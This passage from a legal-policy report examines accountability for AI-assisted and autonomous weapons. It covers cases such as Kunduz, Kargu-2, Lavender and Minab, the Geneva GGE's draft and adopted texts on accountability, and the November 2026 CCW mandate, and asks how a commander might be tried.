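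*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) discusses the Minab strike alongside the Kunduz strike and an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. The Pentagon called the Kabul strike a "tragic mistake" and punished nobody for it.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Jamming in Ukraine often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot shortly before impact. Terminal guidance addresses this problem by having the pilot mark a target on the screen while the link still works, after which software on the drone steers it to the target. Because a person identifies and selects the target, a drone with only this function falls between decision support and a fully autonomous weapon. It would become autonomous if the software could pick another target after losing the marked one.

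Most of the public evidence comes from developers and soldiers describing the technology, and little of it concerns particular strikes. One Ukrainian developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. That figure doesn't measure how often the software mistakes a civilian car for a military one.

There is no known prosecution over an error in terminal guidance, although investigators have examined many drone attacks in which a pilot chose the victim. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson province were crimes against humanity. Its evidence included drone video, some of which showed pilots following people before attacking them. If terminal guidance drifted from an army truck to a bus beside it, the same kind of video could clear the pilot, provided it included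 the moment he marked the truck.

### Reconstructing an autonomous strike

In their 2022 study, Bo and colleagues list several kinds of military inquiry. Some armies routinely assess the results of every strike. Safety investigations look for technical faults, administrative ones establish the facts and may lead to discipline, and criminal ones can lead to a trial. Investigators usually start from the harm and do not decide in advance whether they are looking for a guilty person or a breach by the state.

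If an autonomous munition had destroyed a civilian lorry, investigators would first need the mission record showing who launched the munition, on whose orders, and with what target profile and limits on area and time. They would also need its sensor images and the exact software version, including the recognition threshold. Engineers could then rerun the software on the images to see whether it still classified the lorry as armour. But the images may have burned with the munition, and a later update may have replaced the software.

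Bo and colleagues regard the opacity of machine learning as a serious obstacle, because investigators can see a system's inputs and outputs but not necessarily how it got from one to the other. This may matter less in a criminal case than it seems. If engineers can test a neural network on 1,000 lorries similar to the one it misread and count the errors, a court does not have to know why the network failed, but it does have to know whether anyone had seen such a count before the launch.

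For that, investigators would examine acquisition tests, the weapon's manual, training records and reports of earlier incidents, and find out who had received them. Bo and colleagues warn that complex technology makes it harder to tell a design defect from a user's malice or a state's systemic negligence. They recommend that states classify the ways these weapons fail and decide beforehand who is responsible for each step.

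At Kunduz, the crew could tell investigators what they had believed they were firing at. With an autonomous weapon, nobody would have held any belief about the particular lorry, so investigators would have to rely on the logs instead. The United States and Britain have argued in Geneva that automatic records could make investigations easier. But an army decides what evidence to collect and rarely has to share it. Outside investigators depend on its cooperation unless they act under a binding decision of the Security Council. Bo and colleagues conclude that a weapon whose use nobody could trace would probably be incompatible with IHL and should not be deployed.

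### Law, evidence and willingness to prosecute

| Case | Type of system | Public evidence | Outcome for individuals by December 2026 | Main obstacle to a conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, 2015 | Gunship with a human crew | A detailed military investigation, partly classified | Administrative measures, no criminal charges | Willingness, and the emphasis on intent in war crimes law |
| Kargu-2, 2020 | Autonomous, if used in that mode | A general description by a UN panel, and the maker's denial | No known investigation or charge | Evidence of any unlawful strike |
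| Lavender, from 2023 | Decision support | Anonymous officers, and the army's denial | No known charge over its use | Evidence, and willingness to investigate |
| Minab, 2026 | Decision support in the wider campaign | Video, satellite images and leaked findings | An unpublished investigation, no known charges | Secrecy, and possibly the law on precautions |
| Terminal guidance in Ukraine | Partly automated, with a target chosen by a person | Mostly accounts by developers and soldiers | No known case about a guidance error | Evidence about particular strikes |

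None of these cases is a proven accountability gap in the strict sense. Only the Libyan case may have involved a fully autonomous weapon, and no unlawful strike is known from it. The absence of proven cases is only weak evidence that such gaps are rare, because armies hold most of the records that would reveal one.

Imagining a determined prosecutor with every record helps separate the obstacles to prosecution. After Kunduz, such a prosecutor could at least have brought negligence charges under American military law, so the lack of any trial was partly a choice. In Libya, the records might show that the Kargu-2 hit only soldiers, or that a pilot was flying it.

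Legal responsibility for the Minab strike depends on who read the note about the school. If an officer read it and approved the strike anyway, that officer could be held liable under existing law, and perhaps so could a superior who knew and did nothing. If the note stayed in one database while the planners worked from another, full disclosure would probably show that several people were careless but none knew they were attacking a school. A war crimes charge would then be very difficult, with or without AI. The realistic charge would be dereliction of duty, which only the American military could bring.

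## The Geneva text on accountability and the decision of November 2026

Armies mostly investigate their own strikes and decide whether to punish anyone. Between 2024 and 2026, the governments in the GGE tried to agree on what a state must do about accountability for autonomous weapons. Their drafts covered who remains responsible for a strike, what training officers need and what has to happen after an incident.

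### The 2023 mandate and the rolling text

In November 2023 the CCW's parties told the GGE to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted by Digital Watch). An instrument can be a binding protocol or a declaration with no legal force. This ambiguity let governments that wanted a treaty and governments that refused one work on the same text, but none of them knew whether it would ever be binding.

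Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it, so delegates called it the rolling text. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the last versions: rolling texts of 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, draft reports of 7 July and 3 September, and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

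The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS has five parts, called boxes. Box I describes the weapons, and Box II confirms that IHL applies to them. Box III contains prohibitions and the requirement of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Box IV covers legal reviews, testing and bias, and Box V covers accountability. Most paragraphs use "must" for a duty and "should" for a recommendation.

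### Box V, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 restates existing law that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable "for their decisions" about autonomous weapons, because responsibility cannot pass to machines. An officer therefore answers for the decision to launch, but not for everything the weapon does afterwards. In version B of the lorry strike, no reasonable test would have revealed the fault, so the decision to launch was reasonable and the paragraph gives no ground for punishing the commander.

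The same paragraph calls for states to consider responsibility across the weapon's "entire life cycle", which covers the people who design, test and approve it. A prosecutor would still have to prove that one of them had a guilty state of mind.

Under paragraph 2, the strongest sentence in the box, states "must ensure individual accountability" for the use of these weapons, including by operating them "within a responsible chain of human command and control". The duty applies only "in accordance with their obligations under IHL", which already include prosecuting grave breaches and placing armed forces under responsible command, so the paragraph mostly repeats existing obligations. Without that qualifier, the first phrase could mean that a state may not use a weapon unless some individual will answer for each result, which is close to Robert Sparrow's moral principle.

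The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the group in March that chains of command "will and must always be human", and that real accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. The coalition is right that an officer in the chain may have very little control, and adding the word "human" to "chain of command" does not give that officer better information or more time.

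Paragraph 3 adds more to existing law, but only as a recommendation. States should provide interfaces that operators can understand, instructions for using the weapons, and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. Additional Protocol I already requires commanders to make sure their troops know the law, but it does not require anyone to teach them how often a weapon's software misidentifies a vehicle.

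Paragraph 4 of the December draft requires states to take all appropriate steps to "prevent and suppress violations" by people or on territory under their jurisdiction. The wording closely follows a 1996 protocol to the same convention, which regulates mines and booby traps. The mines protocol also requires penal sanctions for anyone who breaks its rules in an armed conflict and in doing so wilfully kills or seriously injures civilians. The draft has no such requirement, so a state could meet its duty under paragraph 4 with reprimands and retraining, which is largely how the United States responded to the Kunduz strike.

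Paragraph 5 requires "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of IHL, and for taking appropriate action. Customary law already requires states to investigate suspected war crimes, but paragraph 5 covers more, because many violations of IHL, such as a failure to take precautions, are not war crimes. It would clearly cover the Minab strike if an autonomous weapon had carried it out. But the army would run these mechanisms itself, and the draft does not require it to publish the findings or show them to the victims' families.

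### The last week of talks

On 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left, the chair circulated a revised draft. In the transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he says he deleted a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. He explains that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties.

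The chair had also changed a requirement about understanding the weapon. The December draft required states to ensure that the chain of command and the operators *understand* its capabilities and limits. He thought nobody could guarantee that, so the new wording required only that these people *can* understand them. The weaker wording helps a state that never checked whether its officers understood the weapon. It might not help a commander much in court, because the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a superior may have reason to know what is in a report he has not read.

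The chair rewrote two paragraphs near the end of the text to reflect states' differing legal obligations. He said one of them now contained only what was necessary, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". He seems to have been referring to the duty to investigate incidents.

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* investigation of the final day. After the UN switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document. According to the *Post*, they removed the requirement that the weapons be predictable and reliable, a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review AI-identified targets before an attack. The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The US State Department, the Russian foreign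 ministry and the UN did not respond to its questions.

Four days later, at a public preparatory meeting on 8 September, delegates confirmed much of what had been removed from the text but did not name the countries responsible. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for fundamental last-minute changes, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Ireland, Brazil and Norway listed many of the same losses. The attribution to the United States and Russia therefore rests on the *Post*'s sources and on Human Rights Watch, which also named the two countries.

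| Provision | December 2025 draft | Fate in September 2026 | Possible use at a commander's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Included | Not retained as a separate ban | Evidence that the launch was unlawful, though not that it was a crime |
| Duty not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Included | Deleted by the chair | Evidence against officials who bought the weapon |
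| Legal review after a significant modification | Included | Removed | A record of what an update had changed, and who knew |
| Human intervention before the system significantly changes its own mission parameters | Included | Not carried forward | A clearer link between the strike and a person's instructions |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | Included | Removed | Very little |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Absent, but in the June 2026 version | Removed | Records that show how the weapon reached its target |
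| Human review of targets that AI has identified | Absent in those terms | Removed from a later draft | Proof that someone skipped a required check |

The most serious loss for accountability is traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system arrived at a target and which people contributed to the decision. An army that doesn't keep the records this requires can investigate a strike in good faith and still not learn who was at fault.

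The chair added references to predictability, reliability and traceability in the June version, so the last week of talks reversed a recent gain. Brazil's delegate said the references had appeared in every earlier version, but the December draft contains none of these words.

### What the adopted report contains

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on the evening of 4 September. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the report's new description of these weapons, which covers any combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results while nobody operates it. Sari argues that the emphasis on capability makes the description very broad. A sensor in a military network might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it can supply one with data.

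Before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood this description, in a statement transcribed by the United Nations. He said that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets chosen by military personnel, such as a particular enemy formation, and a class of targets within which the machine selects what to attack. Only the second case clearly falls within the description.

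This distinction could matter in the lorry road case. If the commander set the munitions to attack any armoured vehicle they found, they selected targets within a class, and the weapon is covered. He might argue that he sent them against one known column, but that argument should fail, because software that cannot tell the column from a passing lorry does not confine the attack to that column.

The group changed the wording on human involvement from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates during the last week to attach the word "human" to both nouns. Under the new wording, a government could argue that software may supply the control as long as a person exercises judgement at some point. Italy's delegate said on 8 September that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", which could also cover an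 officer who only sets the limits before launch. The requirement is meant to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The December draft referred to international law in general, which includes human rights law.

The report keeps the principle that accountability cannot pass to a machine, and some measures meant to safeguard human responsibility. Germany called the outcome "an excellent result", given how far apart governments had been. France also welcomed the report, but listed "the practical implementation of accountability" among the subjects the group still had to work on. Mexico had wanted stronger provisions on accountability and traceability.

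### Türkiye's statement

Hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate explained the terms on which her government would join the consensus. Türkiye regarded the elements as creating no new legal obligations, and it read the word "must", which appears in at least six paragraphs, as reflecting only the obligations each state already had. She said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant human control at every stage of a weapon's use. She added that Türkiye had not joined Additional Protocol I and did not accept that the paragraphs expressed customary law.

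The last reservation is the most important for a court. Judges identify customary law partly from what states say they are legally obliged to do. Had the text passed without comment, a prosecutor could have cited it as evidence that 128 states considered certain precautions legally required. Türkiye's statement makes that argument harder, at least against Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 is made.

One government's reading does not bind the others, but Panama, which wants a treaty, agreed a few days later that the elements are not binding. It insisted that nobody may use them to weaken existing duties, including the duty to ensure accountability for violations. Both governments concluded that the text leaves existing law unchanged, though Türkiye had worried that it might add to the law and Panama that it might weaken it.

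### What governments wanted next

The group recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years, endorse the adopted elements in November and decide on further work.

Russia told the September meeting that it still believed existing IHL was enough and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Its delegates wanted the GGE to continue as a forum for discussion.

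The United States was more positive about the report and praised its treatment of the human element. But it said the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a state should review a modified system. It proposed a mandate of several years with more meetings each year, expert subgroups, and voluntary exchanges in which states would describe their own practice. Ireland had called the removal of reviews for modified weapons a disappointment, while the United States treated the subject as unfinished work. Both descriptions are accurate, but the United States had helped to remove the provision, which weakens its case for needing more time.

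China said it supported the continuous development of rules within the CCW and a new mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject because it grounds the debate in IHL, and wanted a mandate with broad support that would preserve the consensus. Neither country asked for treaty negotiations.

France said the next mandate could be for negotiations but that it would accept a compromise. Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument" without specifying its legal form. France, Germany, Belgium and Singapore circulated a paper on the available options. Singapore gave the best argument for going slowly, which was that a binding treaty would achieve little if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons refused to join.

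Austria had already answered the request for more discussion. Its delegate said that another mandate to deliberate would not resolve anything still open after ten years of talks, and that states would meanwhile develop conflicting national interpretations of the law. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand also called for negotiations. Panama suggested that if the group was only going to repeat itself, it should meet for no more than five days. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its members.

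The ICRC's delegate said repeatedly that the old mandate was finished, and that the only sensible next step was a protocol. In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to objects that are military "by nature". A tank is military by nature, while a bridge or a civilian lorry becomes a target only because of how an army uses it. The commander on the lorry road would comply with both rules, since he sent his munitions against armoured vehicles. To restrain him, a treaty would also need the limits on area, duration and civilian presence that the ICRC has proposed since 2021.

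### The revision of the American directive

While its diplomats were in Geneva, the US government was changing its policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September.

The revision could affect an American officer more than anything agreed in Geneva. A court-martial can punish a service member for disobeying a regulation or neglecting a duty, and the 2023 directive sets some of those duties, such as using the weapon with appropriate care. If the new version kept the requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" but dropped the limits on time and area, a prosecutor would have fewer specific failures to cite.

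### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia delayed it on the first day by objecting to the agenda, NPR reported, and the United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the opposite camp, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s coverage. They wanted a binding treaty within a year, and most of the states present wanted a mandate to negotiate one.

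Because the CCW works by consensus, the majority could not outvote anyone. After an all-night session, the conference adopted a weaker mandate early on Saturday 21 November. It requires states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons but leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will run for two years, until 2028. It attributes the failure to start formal negotiations to Russia, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes it to opposition from both Russia and the United States.

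The change of verb matters less than the headlines suggested. UN bodies have often used "elaborate" for drafting treaties. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention in 2024. The Geneva mandate, however, specifies only an instrument, and any of the 128 parties can insist that it remain voluntary or block it altogether.

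The decision is still a small advance on the 2023 mandate, in which states agreed to formulate *elements* of an instrument. They have now agreed to work on the instrument itself. One campaigner called the deal a "nothing burger". The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a treaty.

Supporters of a treaty could also turn to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and a year later it adopted another by 166 to 3. In November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 156 to 5 in favour of a further text, with the United States joining Russia in opposing it. These resolutions are not binding, but they show that a large majority would probably support negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.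 South Africa, which favours negotiations, warned in September against leaving the CCW because rival forums could deepen the divisions. A treaty made elsewhere would also face Singapore's objection, since the United States, Russia and China have all stayed out of the mine ban.

### A commander on trial under the adopted text

Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that under the existing rules "the commander remains accountable". That is true of the commander's duties, but the report of September 2026 would not make a court more likely to convict in two of the three versions of the lorry strike. In version A, the operator who knowingly attacked civilian lorries and the commander who let him were already guilty. In version B, nobody could have known of the fault, and a duty on states to ensure accountability does not create a new crime to cover such a case.

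Version C is less clear. The commander learns that his munitions have destroyed a civilian lorry, sets no new limits and orders another launch. The judges in Bemba's appeal wanted trial courts to identify concrete steps that a diligent commander would have taken, and a list that 128 states had accepted would be a useful source of such steps. But the GGE had already recommended limits on targets, duration and scope in 2023, so a prosecutor did not need the new report to cite those limits.

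The defence could also cite the report, because it keeps responsibility with humans and so treats the weapon as something people use. This counts against Buchan and Tsagourias's theory that a machine can be a subordinate. The prosecutor would have to rely on a crime by the operator, as before. At the ICC that crime still requires intent or knowledge, and the report's paragraphs on training and command do not change that standard.

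The instrument due in 2028 could change the result if states borrowed the penal clause from the mines protocol. Suppose a new protocol forbade the use of autonomous munitions on roads with heavy civilian traffic unless someone could intervene, and required states to punish anyone who broke that rule and wilfully killed civilians. If national courts read "wilfully" to include recklessness, as the ICRC does in Additional Protocol I, they could convict the commander in version C for knowingly taking the risk.

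Such a clause has a precedent in the mines protocol, which the United States, Russia and China all joined, though they now resist a treaty. By joining, they accepted criminal penalties for misusing mines, which are among the oldest autonomous weapons. The American War Crimes Act makes it a federal crime to wilfully kill civilians in breach of the protocol.
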